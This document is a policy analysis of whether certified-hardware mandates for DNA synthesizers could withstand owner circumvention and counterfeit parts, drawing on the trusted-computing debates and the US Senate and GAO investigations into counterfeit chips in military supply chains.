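Some opponents would reject a mandate even if it worked, because they think people should control the machines they own. Seth Schoen, then a technologist at EFF, took this position when computer companies proposed putting security chips in PCs. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), he supported hardware that protected users from attackers but objected that the leading designs would also let outsiders enforce policies on a computer against its owner's wishes. In EFF's announcement of the report, he complained about "treating computer owners themselves as the bad guys".

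Cory Doctorow's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (Boing Boing, 2012) describes two ways to use the same security chip. In what he calls "lockdown", the chip comes with a list of trusted keys, and the computer will start only software signed with one of them. In what he calls "certainty", the owner chooses the keys, and the chip reports whether the software has a signature from someone the owner trusts. A certified-hardware mandate requires lockdown, because an owner who could choose the keys could add their own and approve any job.

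In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed letting owners make their computers give inaccurate attestations, which would undermine attestation. LWN, a news site about free software, explained that an owner physically at the machine could make modified software look like something else. A laboratory could then remove the signature check from its synthesizer's software and have the security chip report the approved version. The reagent company would receive a valid signature and ship the chemicals. Schoen thought owners should have this power so that other companies could not dictate what software they ran, but the reagent company can protect people only if the owner lacks it.

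EFF also argues in its recent articles on 3D printers that if a manufacturer stops supporting a printer or goes out of business, the owner may need other software to keep using it, and some of the proposed bills would have made installing that software a crime. EFF worries, too, that governments and companies would find other uses for the blocking system. A tractor company might use it to reject replacement parts, for example, or a repressive government might use it to block political symbols.

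These arguments are strongest for personal computers and hobby printers. An owner's right to run any job on a DNA synthesizer is much harder to defend, because the people who might die in an epidemic have no say in what the owner makes. But owners who consider a restriction illegitimate may remove it without guilt and teach others how. Anyone enforcing a mandate would have to deal with that reaction whether or not the objection is justified.

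### The questions that divide the two cases

Supporters and skeptics could accept all of this reasoning and still disagree about how many look-alikes would get through. Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions about what happens in practice:

1. Do fakes reach careful buyers? If they get past military contractors with money, expertise and strict purchasing rules, an ordinary laboratory will have trouble keeping them out.
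2. Can anyone tell a fake from the real thing? A buyer needs a test that is cheap enough to use on every device, and that counterfeiters can't learn to pass.
3. Does the law forbid the look-alike? Police and customs officers can seize a board with a forged certificate, but they may have no grounds to touch one that its maker honestly sells without a check.
4. Do owners want it? If many do, better tests and more reliable dealers won't be enough.
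5. Can anyone act after the sale? If a manufacturer, supplier or government can disable a look-alike or cut off something it needs, a mandate can survive some mistakes at the point of sale. Otherwise, each one that gets through may work for as long as its owner can maintain it.

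## How counterfeit parts entered American weapons

In 2011 the Senate Armed Services Committee investigated how counterfeit parts were getting past American defense contractors. These contractors have strong reasons to keep fakes out, because their contracts set strict quality rules and their customers' lives may depend on a single part. They also have engineers who can open a chip and examine it.

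### How scrap became new chips

Much of the raw material was electronic waste that the United States and other countries shipped to Shantou, a city in southern China. Thomas Sharpe, the independent distributor who testified at the committee's November hearing, visited Shantou in July 2008. He saw scrap piled outside buildings across large areas of the town and bins full of expensive brand-name chips from old circuit boards.

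Workers took the boards apart by hand or burned the chips off them. They washed the chips in a river and dried them on the bank, or tipped sacks of them onto the sidewalk for the monsoon rain to clean.

The top of a chip shows its part number, a manufacturing date code, and marks for its speed or temperature range. To disguise the chips, the counterfeiters sanded off these markings, often recoated the surface to hide the scratches, a step called blacktopping, and then printed new markings with modern equipment. A dealer in nearby Guiyu told Business Week that his employees relabeled used commercial chips as military ones. The chips came from computer boards of the 1980s and 1990s, but he marked them with dates after 2000 because customers wanted newer ones. The finished chips went to the electronics markets of Shenzhen or to buyers on the internet.

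Most of this happened openly. Sharpe's interpreter told him that local brokers and manufacturers knowingly bought counterfeits in Shenzhen for 70 percent less than genuine parts, accepting that up to 15 percent might not work. Sellers told foreign brokers, however, that the same goods were new. People in Shantou described the business to Sharpe as a green way to reuse discarded parts.

The same trade served both willing and deceived buyers, who differed mainly in what the seller told them. Under a certified-hardware mandate, a workshop that made unchecked synthesizer boards for people who wanted them could likewise sell the rest abroad with forged certificates.

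Counterfeiters also adapted to inspections. Inspectors commonly wiped chips with acetone, which removes cheap coatings. In August 2009 Sharpe's company, SMT, warned the military about a new coating that resisted acetone and looked just like a manufacturer's own surface. In June 2011 SMT reported a way to remove a chip's markings without having to recoat it. It reported a third technique, for ceramic chips, the day before the hearing.

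### The committee's 1,800 cases

The committee's staff asked a number of large contractors and some of their testing companies about suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. The companies reported about 1,800 cases involving around 1 million parts. The staff traced the parts in about 100 of these cases back from seller to seller. More than 70 percent of these trails led to China, and most of the others ended at places in Canada and Britain known for reselling Chinese parts.

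Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012) reported the 70 percent figure as a share of all the parts. At the hearing, Levin, the committee's chairman, had described it as a share of the 100 or so traced cases, which is a much weaker statistic.

The 1,800 cases show that counterfeits were regularly reaching major contractors, but they don't include fakes that nobody noticed. The committee published its final report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), the following May. The report faulted the Defense Department and its contractors for failing to detect, test or report counterfeit parts, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012).

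### The SH-60B helicopter's transistors

The longest trail of suspect parts described at the hearing ended at the SH-60B, a Navy helicopter that hunts submarines and ships. Its night-vision unit also contains the laser that guides its Hellfire missiles. Raytheon delivered three of these units with suspect transistors, and one went to the USS Gridley in the Pacific.

The transistors had passed through seven companies:

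1. Huajie Electronics, in Shenzhen, sold them to Pivotal Electronics, a British distributor.
2. Pivotal sold them to E-Warehouse in California.
3. E-Warehouse sold them to Thomson Broadcast, a Massachusetts company, in April 2008.
4. Thomson sent them away as electronic scrap, mixed in with 72 pounds of surplus stock.
5. The scrap went to Technology Conservation Group (TCG), which both recycled electronics and distributed parts. The transistors seemed to be in their original packaging, so TCG sold them as new to Texas Spectrum Electronics in July 2010.
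6. Texas Spectrum put them in filters that protect the night-vision unit from electrical interference, and sold the filters to Raytheon.
7. Raytheon installed the filters and delivered the units to the Navy.

Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name was on the transistors, told the committee it believed they were not Fairchild devices. The Navy said a failed filter could disable the night-vision unit, which the helicopter needed for Hellfire missions against ships.

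A policy of never buying from China would not have protected Raytheon or Texas Spectrum, since both bought from American companies. By then the parts had passed through the scrap trade and were being sold as new. The weak point was TCG's decision to trust the packaging. TCG later heard from a laboratory that other parts from the same lot were suspect, but did not tell Texas Spectrum. Raytheon learned of the problem from the committee's investigators and wrote to the Navy on September 8, 2011, more than a year after Texas Spectrum bought the transistors.

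### The C-27J's display and the P-8A's ice detector

The C-27J is an Air Force transport plane whose cockpit displays show fuel use, engine status and warnings. L-3 Display Systems, which made the displays, noticed in November 2010 that the failure rate of one type of memory chip had risen from 8.5 percent to 27 percent. The same type had already failed on a military aircraft in June. A laboratory found several abnormalities, including blacktopping, but by then L-3 had installed chips from the suspect lot in more than 500 displays for several kinds of aircraft.

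The chips came from Hong Dark Electronic Trade in Shenzhen through a California distributor, Global IC Trading Group. L-3 Display Systems had already found another counterfeit lot from Hong Dark in October 2009. Global IC also told L-3 about a third lot a year before the hearing, but L-3 had those chips tested only after the committee's staff asked about them. In all, Hong Dark had supplied more than 28,000 parts to L-3 divisions through Global IC. At least 14,000 were suspect, and nobody knew whether the rest were genuine.

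L-3 Display Systems soon told its customer, the Italian company Alenia, about the chips. L-3 Integrated Systems, the next company up the chain and another L-3 division, said it learned of them only through the committee's investigation. It told the Air Force on September 19, 2011, ten months after the discovery and one day before the committee's staff was due to meet the Air Force about the aircraft.

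Boeing took even longer with the P-8A, a Navy patrol plane based on the 737. In December 2009 an ice detector failed on Boeing's flight line because a chip had fallen out of its socket and was rattling inside. BAE Systems, which made the detector, found that this chip and dozens of others from the same lot were used parts, probably sanded and remarked. Some had bent leads, and chips that should have been identical were different sizes. BAE told Boeing in January 2010 that the parts were unacceptable. Boeing did not tell the Navy until August 17, 2011, nineteen months later and after the committee had asked about the parts. It wrote, in a message marked critical, that one of them "should be replaced immediately."

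### How the parts got past inspection

BAE hired Tandex Test Labs in California to find the ice-detector chips and screen them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex bought around 300 through a Florida company, which had gotten them from an affiliate of a Shenzhen seller. Tandex screened the first 50 and sent BAE the other 250 without inspecting them.

L-3's memory chips got through because the seller chose which chips were tested. The Chinese suppliers sent the distributor 18 chips, which passed as authentic, and then sold another 10,000 for L-3 to use. L-3's procedures at the time let it accept these without further testing. If half of a large batch is fake and a buyer picks 18 chips at random, the chance that all 18 are genuine is about 1 in 260,000, but a good result is almost no evidence about the batch when the seller picks the chips.

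Levin described a version of the same trick for chips sold on reels. Buyers often test chips from the beginning, middle and end of a reel, so a counterfeiter can splice genuine chips into those places. Aarne and Petrie's plan to test new FlexHEG devices would avoid this if inspectors chose the devices themselves and kept their choice secret until the devices left the factory.

These contractors had the money and skill to be careful, but in these cases they weren't very careful. Random sampling and complete screening would have given BAE and L-3 a much better chance of catching the counterfeits, so the record is less discouraging for a mandate than it first seems. But an ordinary DNA laboratory is unlikely to inspect a controller board more thoroughly than BAE inspected a part for a Navy aircraft.

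### Why a part can pass its tests and fail later

Some engineers thought the danger was exaggerated. Contractors test finished systems under heat, vibration and other stresses, and a Boeing engineer told the committee that many used parts are about as reliable as new ones. On this view, if a system containing a counterfeit passes the tests, the counterfeit should work.

These tests mostly show whether a part works now, not how long it will last. A used chip may be near the end of its life. The heat used to remove it from a board can separate layers inside it, and rough removal can crack its sealed case, letting in humidity that slowly corrodes the circuit. Xilinx, whose chips the counterfeiters had imitated in the P-8A's ice detector, told the committee that such parts might work at first, but that it would be "next to impossible" to predict how much life they had left.

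General Patrick O'Reilly, director of the Missile Defense Agency, had dealt with seven counterfeit incidents since 2006. They involved about 1,300 parts, all from distributors that the original makers had not authorized. He knew of no in-flight failure caused by a counterfeit, but he did not want a $2 part to ruin a $12 million interceptor. In the most expensive case, Honeywell had bought suspect memory chips from an independent distributor for the mission computers of THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles. The agency said that if the chips had failed, the missile would probably have failed too.

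Levin said taxpayers had paid nearly $2.7 million for the THAAD repair, which is hard to reconcile with O'Reilly's figures. In his written statement, O'Reilly gave a figure of $3 million for this case. He told the hearing that rework in all the agency's cases had cost $4.5 million. He said the agency had paid $352,000 of that and industry $1.35 million, and that the agency had yet to settle the rest.

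In 2009 O'Reilly barred the agency's contractors from buying through independent distributors without its approval. The agency inspected 51 of these distributors and judged 61 percent a moderate or high risk. Its experience supports the case for buying from authorized distributors, though people who screen brokers' parts more closely will also find more fakes among them.

Failures helped expose the counterfeits in the C-27J, the P-8A and some of the missile agency's equipment. A look-alike synthesizer board might never be exposed that way, because it could be new and well made, and produce correct DNA for years. To find out that the proof check was missing, someone would have to send it a job that a certified board should refuse.

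### GAO's undercover purchases

The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, to try buying military parts online. For GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators invented a company with an owner, employees, a website and an entry in the government's register of contractors. They applied to join three internet trading platforms. One admitted the company without all the documents it had requested, another accepted it with fictitious references, and the third turned it down. None contacted the references.

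The investigators asked for new parts in their original packaging, and 396 vendors replied. Of these, 334 were in China, 25 in the United States and 37 elsewhere. For each order the investigators took the first of the lowest-priced vendors that gave enough information to complete a purchase. They bought 16 parts this way from 13 vendors, all in China:

| What GAO asked for | Parts bought | Result |
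|---|---|---|
| Obsolete or rare parts with genuine part numbers | 7 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Genuine part numbers, with dates after the maker had stopped production | 5 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Part numbers that had never existed | 4 | All bogus |

"Suspect counterfeit" is the strongest verdict an independent laboratory gives, because only the maker can declare a part counterfeit. The laboratory in this case was SMT, Sharpe's company, which competes with the vendors it was assessing. But the makers confirmed when production of the parts had ended, and at least one said the markings did not match its system.

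The result of 16 out of 16 is less damning than it sounds. Nine of the orders were for impossible dates or invented numbers, which no honest vendor could have filled, so they tested whether anyone would supply a fake. The other seven were a fairer test of whether a buyer could get a genuine part, and all seven failed. But GAO sought scarce parts at the lowest prices for those orders, and counterfeits are most likely under those conditions. GAO warned against using its sample to estimate how common counterfeiting is.

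One of the parts GAO ordered was a multiplexer, a chip that handles signals from several sources, of a type used in at least 63 weapon systems. When SMT applied a strong solvent to the chip, it found traces of another manufacturer's name and a different part number. The vendor had sold a different chip under the multiplexer's number. Someone could evade a certified-hardware mandate in the same way, by printing a certified chip's number on an uncertified one.

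GAO also requested parts using invented part numbers and received 40 offers, all from vendors in China. Buyers could screen brokers the same way at little cost, by requesting a nonexistent part and dropping any broker that claimed to have it, at least until counterfeiters learned to look up the numbers first.

### Customs and prosecution

Customs officers might have stopped more counterfeits at the border. Until 2008, an officer could send the manufacturer a photograph of a suspicious chip and the codes printed on it. Only the manufacturer could interpret the codes, using its confidential records. Brian Toohey of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the hearing that companies could quickly settle almost 85 percent of such requests. In 2008 customs began blacking out everything in the photographs except the trademark, to protect officers from prosecution for disclosing confidential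 information. Counterfeiters could print a convincing trademark, so the photographs became almost useless.

Prosecutors could charge American importers but could do little about sellers in Shenzhen. VisionTech, a Florida company, imported nearly 60,000 counterfeit chips between 2007 and 2009 and took in almost $16 million, or roughly $270 a chip. Its customers included major defense contractors, and some of its chips were for systems that help ships tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The company's administrator was sentenced to 38 months in prison. Toohey called this the first felony conviction for trafficking in counterfeit chips, although people in the industry told Sharpe they had seen counterfeits as far back as the 1960s.

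### Section 818 and the rules on cost, sources and reporting

Congress acted quickly to address counterfeit parts in section 818 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012, which President Obama signed in December 2011. One provision let customs resume sharing unredacted photographs and samples with manufacturers.

Section 818 also stopped contractors from charging the government for counterfeit parts or the work of replacing them. Under many military contracts, the government reimburses a contractor's costs and adds a fee. Levin had complained that this left taxpayers paying for repairs unless the government could prove that the contractor knew about the fake. At first the ban had no exceptions, but Congress added one in the defense act for 2013 and widened it in the act for 2016. A contractor can now recover these costs if it has a detection system that the Defense Department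 has approved, got the part from a permitted source or from the government, and reports the counterfeit within 60 days of learning about it.

The original law made contractors pay in every case, as Levin had wanted. The exception gives them less reason to hide fakes, because a contractor that bought carefully now loses its reimbursement if it doesn't report them.

The Defense Department carried out section 818 in stages. Its purchasing rulebook, the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (DFARS, 2014), set out definitions and required systems for detecting counterfeit parts. Contractors must, for example, control their stocks of obsolete parts and screen reports in the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), the database for warning other buyers. The rules apply directly to prime contractors subject to federal cost accounting standards. But according to Crowell & Moring's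 *Department of Defense Final Rule on Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, these contractors must pass the requirements down to subcontractors at every level, including small businesses and sellers of ordinary commercial products.

A second rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (DFARS, 2016), extended the law. Its current provisions on where contractors may buy parts are in *246.870-2 Policy*. If a part is still in production or in authorized stock, the contractor must get it from the original maker, an authorized supplier, or a supplier that buys only from those two. For other parts, contractors may use suppliers they have vetted themselves, but they are responsible for the parts' authenticity. The government can review these choices, but contractors may proceed unless the department objects. A contractor that has to go outside these channels must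 notify the government and test the parts.

Under these rules, Texas Spectrum could not have relied on the packaging of TCG's transistors. It would have had to buy the part from Fairchild or an authorized supplier if either had it. Otherwise, someone would have had to vet TCG or test what it sold. Because the military still needs obsolete parts, brokers can still legally supply them, although these parts carry the greatest risk.

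Reporting remained a weakness. In its 2016 report *Counterfeit Parts*, GAO counted 526 suspect-counterfeit reports in GIDEP for fiscal years 2011 through 2015, most of them from contractors. Some of the agencies and companies that GAO consulted thought better purchasing partly explained a recent decline in reports. But the Defense Department had no department-level oversight to ensure that its own agencies reported what they found, and it had no standard for how much evidence a report needed. Without these checks, the decline could reflect either fewer counterfeits or less reporting.

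### Where the rules stand in 2026

The May 2026 edition of DFARS's *246.870-0 Scope* confirms that the counterfeit rules are still based on section 818. Only Congress can repeal that section, but officials can reword the rules, and the government is now rewriting its purchasing regulations. Contracting officers have used a revised version of the quality-assurance rules since February 2026 under a *Class Deviation* from the Department of War, the Defense Department's new name. Faegre Drinker's *Second Quarter 2026 Government Contracts Policy and Regulatory Review* (2026) reports that the wider federal overhaul has since moved to formal rulemaking, with public comment.

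The newest proposals concern where electronics come from, whether or not they are counterfeit. In July 2026 the department asked for comments on DFARS Case 2022-D011, which would implement a ban on certain printed circuit boards from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026) describes this as an advance notice, which comes before a proposed rule. According to ExecutiveGov, companies seeking waivers would have to meet a new framework for assuring hardware.

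A separate rule, proposed in February 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying many products that contain certain semiconductors. The ban would take effect on December 23, 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026). According to JD Supra's *FAR Council Proposes Rule Restricting Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*, contractors would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their supply chains and either certify that they comply or disclose the restricted chips. They might also have to report any later discoveries within 72 hours.

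A certificate based on a reasonable inquiry can still be wrong. Texas Spectrum could have said truthfully that it bought its transistors from an American company, and that company could have said it got them from another in Massachusetts. The committee's staff traced the parts to Shenzhen only by asking each seller in turn where they had come from.

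## How common counterfeit parts are

Nobody knows what share of electronic parts are counterfeit. To calculate it, someone would need to know how many parts of a given kind people bought and how many were fake. Published figures instead measure things such as lost sales, customs seizures or buyers' reports. The Semiconductor Industry Association acknowledged in *Winning the Battle Against Counterfeit Semiconductor Products* (2013) that measuring the problem accurately "is not possible", but the same paper contains the two dollar figures that people still quote most often.

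### The $7.5 billion and $169 billion figures

Brian Toohey, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said in spoken testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in November 2011 that counterfeiting costs American chipmakers more than $7.5 billion a year. He did not explain how he got the figure, and it does not appear in his written testimony, *Counterfeit Semiconductors* (2011). In 2013, the association's only source for it was the spoken testimony.

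Toohey said the $7.5 billion meant nearly 11,000 lost American jobs. The jobs figure was probably calculated from the dollar figure, so it probably isn't separate evidence. According to Toohey, American chip companies had sales of about $140 billion and employed nearly 200,000 people in the United States, or one worker for every $700,000 of sales. Dividing $7.5 billion by $700,000 gives about 10,700 jobs.

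An estimate of lost sales depends heavily on how many buyers of fakes would otherwise have bought the real thing. GAO called this the substitution rate in *Intellectual Property* (2010), a review of attempts to measure counterfeiting. GAO explained that each fake replaces one genuine sale only if it is almost as good as the original, costs the full price, and deceives the buyer. Many counterfeit chips fail at least one of these conditions. Some also imitate chips that the original maker no longer produces, so it has no new ones to sell.

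Estimates of lost sales also omit the costs to whoever installs a counterfeit part. Daniel DiMase, who runs the company Aerocyonics, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* that the real cost, including delays, requalification and security risks, is about ten times the usual estimates of $7 billion to $10 billion a year.

The $169 billion figure comes from the market research firm IHS. According to Electronic Design's *Top 5 Most Counterfeited Parts Represent a $169 Billion Potential Challenge*, IHS identified the five types of semiconductor most often reported as counterfeit in 2011, including memory chips and microprocessors, and added up that year's semiconductor revenue in the markets that use those types. IHS called the total "potential annual risk", but most of it was presumably money paid for genuine chips.

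Talukder and colleagues nevertheless value the counterfeit chips themselves at $169 billion. That can't be right, because it would mean more than half of all chip sales were fake. Toohey said American companies' $140 billion was nearly half of the world market in 2010, which puts the whole market at roughly $300 billion. Robotics and Automation News' *Fake chips have been around forever, so how can manufacturers fight them?* credits DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a 2017 estimate of $170 billion in losses. This looks like the same number, rounded up and attributed to a new source. The article also dates the $7.5 billion estimate to 2017, six years after Toohey gave it to the Senate.

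Government figures can be just as hard to trace. GAO looked for the origins of three loss estimates that people credited to federal agencies:

- The FBI had put American businesses' losses from counterfeiting at $200 billion to $250 billion a year in a 2002 press release, but had no record of the data or method.
- Customs had published an estimate of $200 billion and 750,000 jobs. In 2009 it told its staff to stop using these numbers, but another part of the same department carried on.
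- A trade association credited the Federal Trade Commission with an estimate that fake car parts cost the industry $3 billion in sales. The commission could find no sign that it had ever produced one.

GAO still thought counterfeiting was a sizeable problem. Its objection was to the totals, which nobody could check.

Toohey testified that as many as 15 percent of the spare and replacement chips the Pentagon buys are counterfeit, which was the closest his testimony came to giving a rate. He attributed the figure to "some experts", and his footnote leads to a 2008 BusinessWeek article. Even if the experts were right, 15 percent was their upper limit, and it applied to a buyer that needs unusually many obsolete parts. The association argued in 2013 that the total number of counterfeits must be very large, because the military market has so many and accounts for less than 1 percent of the world's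 chip sales. But in the same paragraph it said that the military is particularly prone to counterfeits, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from the military to the whole market.

### Estimates from customs seizures

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has a more systematic method. It compares customs seizures with trade statistics to estimate which products, from which economies, are most likely to be counterfeit, then uses the results to value the trade in fakes. It estimated that world trade in counterfeit information and communication technology (ICT) goods was worth $143 billion in 2013. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reports that this meant 6.5 percent of ICT products were fake, but it describes the $143 billion as lost sales, when the OECD was estimating the value of goods traded. *Mapping the real routes of trade in fake goods*, a brochure using the same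 method, gives 5.3 percent and $121 billion for a different category, electronics and electrical equipment.

Both percentages cover categories that include finished products such as phones and chargers, which people counterfeit for different reasons and sell through different channels, so neither is a rate for chips. *Mapping Global Trade in Fakes 2025* (2025), which has the OECD's most recent total, puts trade in counterfeit goods of every kind at $467 billion in 2021, or 2.3 percent of world imports.

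The OECD estimated that trade in all counterfeit and pirated goods amounted to as much as $509 billion in 2016. People sometimes mistake broad totals like this for figures about chips. Chuang, Lai and Griffith's *Counterfeit IC Detection Using RF Excited Signals and AI-assisted Classification*, for example, cites the OECD for a $500 billion trade in pirated chips. That would nearly equal total chip sales, real and fake, which were $526 billion in 2023.

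Seizures depend on how hard customs officers look. GAO compared the 25 busiest American ports for goods that counterfeiters are likely to copy. For each dollar of these imports, the top three ports seized more than 100 times as much as the bottom five. GAO concluded that seizures might give a minimum for counterfeit imports but do not indicate the actual level.

Officers also have little incentive to look for chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2019) complained to the government that a port gets credit for the value of what it seizes. A fake chip might count for only 10 cents, even if it could ruin a $1,000 system. Counterfeiters had also begun importing blank chips and printing the false brand afterwards. Officers cannot seize a blank chip as counterfeit because it carries no false mark.

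### What the incident counts measure

Two databases collect reports of suspect parts. The government runs GIDEP to warn contractors, and ERAI, a company that tracks problem parts and suppliers, runs the other. ERAI recorded 768 parts in 2022, 786 in 2023 and 1,055 in 2024. The total fell 29 percent to 748 in 2025, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*.

Most of that rise and fall came from a single report. In May 2024 the US government reported 248 counterfeit fan assemblies, as Akhoundov notes in *2024 Annual Report*. Without them, the 2024 total would have been 807, and the fall in 2025 would have been only about 7 percent.

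A "part" in ERAI's counts is presumably a model number rather than an individual chip, because ERAI tracks how many parts people have reported before. One entry could therefore stand for a single chip or thousands. The Senate committee's 1,800 cases averaged more than 500 parts each. About 31 percent of ERAI's 2025 entries were "nonconforming", meaning they failed a test or departed from the specification without enough evidence of counterfeiting. That leaves roughly 515 entries for suspected counterfeits in a world market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

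The number of reports also depends on who is willing and able to make them. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied about 80 percent of ERAI's 2025 entries. Component makers supplied 4 percent, and companies that build finished equipment supplied less than 1 percent, about seven entries. Reports fell in 2020 while chip sales rose, according to SMT007 Magazine (2024), because the pandemic had closed factories and fewer people were at work to file reports.

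Companies find many counterfeit parts that they never report to a database. In a Commerce Department survey, 387 companies and organizations in the defense and industrial supply chains reported 9,356 counterfeit incidents for 2008. The Semiconductor Industry Association counted 11 reports to the GIDEP database that year. The two sources may define an incident differently, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 800 to one.

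Companies had reasons not to report counterfeit parts. Contractors worried about the legal consequences of calling a part counterfeit without proof, and equipment makers feared for their reputations. Since December 2019, a federal rule listed by ERAI has required government contractors to report certain counterfeit and suspect parts to GIDEP. A rise in reports after such a rule may only mean that more contractors are following it.

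If reports and seizures both followed the true number of fakes, they should tend to rise and fall together. The association's figures for the United States show that they often didn't:

| Year | Reports to GIDEP | Customs seizures of counterfeit chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 105 | 180 |
| 2013 | 46 | 228 |
| 2014 | 170 | 240 |
| 2015 | 56 | 447 |
| 2016 | 65 | 386 |
| 2017 | 25 | 123 |
| 2018 | 18 | 142 |

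The two sets of figures moved in opposite directions in four of the six year-to-year changes. The customs figures are for fiscal years, which may explain some of the mismatch. The association did not believe that counterfeiting had nearly disappeared by 2018. It pointed to the prosecution of Rogelio Vasquez, a California parts seller, in which the authorities seized more than 160,000 counterfeit and suspected counterfeit devices.

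ERAI recorded 165 suspect capacitors during the capacitor shortage of 2019 and six in 2024, which fits the idea that shortages attract counterfeiters. Buying parts that are still in production does not rule out counterfeits. Of the parts reported in 2025, about 60 percent were obsolete and 36 percent were still in production.

Akhoundov offers one possible reason why reports of counterfeits did not rise with chip sales in 2025. About 35 percent of the growth in sales came from advanced AI components, which he thinks are harder to counterfeit. That would help a mandate on AI chips, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that these chips are harder to counterfeit.

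### The claim that recycled chips are 80 percent of counterfeits

In 2014, Guin, Huang and colleagues wrote that recycled and remarked parts together accounted for more than 80 percent of reported counterfeit incidents. Talukder and colleagues write more broadly that recycled chips make up more than 80 percent of the counterfeit market. They leave out the remarked parts and treat reported incidents as the whole market.

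Recycled and remarked chips are probably overrepresented in reports because inspectors can recognize them more easily, for example by a sanded surface or an old date code under new ink. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2013 that counterfeiters sometimes put the silicon from an old chip in a new package, which leaves no altered markings to detect. Extra chips that a factory makes without authorization might look exactly like its authorized ones.

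Electrical tests also miss many fakes. Of the suspected counterfeits reported to ERAI in 2025, 24 percent had passed an electrical test and 12 percent had failed one. ERAI had no electrical result for the rest. The parts that passed were identified by other means, such as surface inspection. ERAI's database would not include a fake that passed every test buyers use.

### Failure rates at test laboratories

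White Horse Laboratories carried out more than 18,000 test operations in May 2026, according to *Quality Inspection Report for Electronic Components* (Read, 2026). Most of the components met their specifications, but the laboratory was concerned about how many didn't.

That share covers only parts that customers sent for testing. Customers pay for tests mainly when they doubt a part or its seller, and few would send in parts bought directly from the manufacturer. Suppose brokers sell 10,000 batches of chips, 100 of them fake, and buyers send the 500 most suspicious batches to a laboratory. If 60 of those are fake, the laboratory finds a rate of 12 percent when the true rate is 1 percent, and the other 40 fake batches go into products untested.

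One chip may go through a visual inspection, an X-ray and a functional test, so the number of test operations can exceed the number of parts tested. A chip that fails may be genuine but damaged or badly made.

### What a sound study would need

A better study would choose parts and sellers at random from a list of what manufacturers buy. Researchers would pose as ordinary customers and buy from authorized distributors, independent distributors and online marketplaces, keeping the results for each channel separate. GAO's undercover buyers also posed as ordinary customers, but they deliberately ordered rare parts and parts that could not exist.

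Every purchase would then go through the full range of tests, including opening some of the chips, and the original makers would check the codes against their records. To measure the laboratory's mistakes, the researchers would mix in parts they knew to be genuine or fake, without telling the laboratory which they were.

The study would have to be large, because counterfeits may be rare in some channels. If researchers bought 1,000 parts and found five fakes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a channel's rate was below 0.1 percent, they would need to buy about 3,000 parts and find no fakes. The parts would also have to come from many batches, since 3,000 genuine chips from one reel would be little evidence about the next reel.

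In the defense act for 2016, Congress ordered a study of the presence, scope and effects of counterfeit parts in military equipment already in use. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2019 comments to the government cited no results from such a study. The association argued that GIDEP understated the problem, pointing to prosecutions and to private databases with much higher numbers.

Even a low rate could matter, because electronic products contain so many parts. Suppose that 0.5 percent of open-market parts are counterfeit, and that a manufacturer buys all 200 parts for a circuit board there. If each part is an independent draw, the chance that the board contains at least one counterfeit is

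1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. But counterfeits usually come in batches. If the 200 parts came from 20 batches, each entirely genuine or entirely fake, the chance would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 percent. A manufacturer would need to know how fakes cluster as well as how common they are.

### The rate that matters to a mandate

Counterfeits of most of those 200 parts are much less of a threat to a certified-hardware mandate. A counterfeit capacitor might make a DNA synthesizer break down, but it probably wouldn't let the machine run an unsigned job. The important part is the one that decides whether the pumps run. At the same rate, that part has a 0.5 percent chance of being counterfeit, and if the counterfeit is a recycled chip, its signature check may still work.

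Many machines without a working check contain no counterfeit parts. In a hypothetical country with 10,000 synthesizers, dealers have sold 20 with fake controllers, owners have disabled the check in 80, and another 300 are older than the mandate. In total, 4 percent lack a working check, but counterfeiting statistics would include at most the 20 fakes, or 0.2 percent.

The relevant figure for a mandate is the share of dangerous machines whose controlling device lacks a working proof check, which no published estimate measures. Inspectors could estimate it by visiting a random sample of registered machines and sending each one a harmless test job that a certified device should refuse. They would miss machines that owners had kept off the register.

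Even a low share of counterfeits could be too high for synthesizers. At 4 percent, 400 of 10,000 machines could make a dangerous virus, and a buyer who wanted one of those would not choose at random.

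## Genuine chips sold outside authorized channels

Counterfeiting statistics also leave out genuine devices that reach the wrong buyer, usually through the gray market. Most gray-market trade is legal, but it creates two problems for a certified-hardware mandate. Counterfeits mix with genuine parts most easily in brokers' stock, and resellers can sell restricted devices to people the maker would have turned away.

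### How genuine chips reach brokers

Much of a broker's stock is surplus bought from other companies. Chips for automated assembly often come on reels of several thousand, so a manufacturer that needs 2,200 may have to buy 3,000. Chipmakers also often refuse late cancellations, so a company whose product has flopped may have to take delivery of parts it can't use. If the authorized distributor won't take the surplus back, the company can probably sell it to a broker.

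Price differences also bring genuine chips into the gray market. A chipmaker may charge a large phone company much less than a small one, so the large company can order more than it needs and resell the extra at a profit. Parallel importers buy chips in countries where the maker's price is low and sell them where it is high.

Cloud companies also replace their servers every few years, and dealers remove the processors, memory and GPUs that still work. The dealers can legally sell these parts as used, though a later seller may clean them up and sell them as new.

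Suppose a dishonest broker buys 950 genuine chips with their original invoice, adds 50 remarked ones, and sells all 1,000 as genuine. A buyer who tests five chips at random will find nothing wrong about 77 percent of the time. The next broker may resell the lot in good faith. Someone could hide fake synthesizer boards in a shipment of certified ones the same way.

### The shortages of 2021–2022 and 2026

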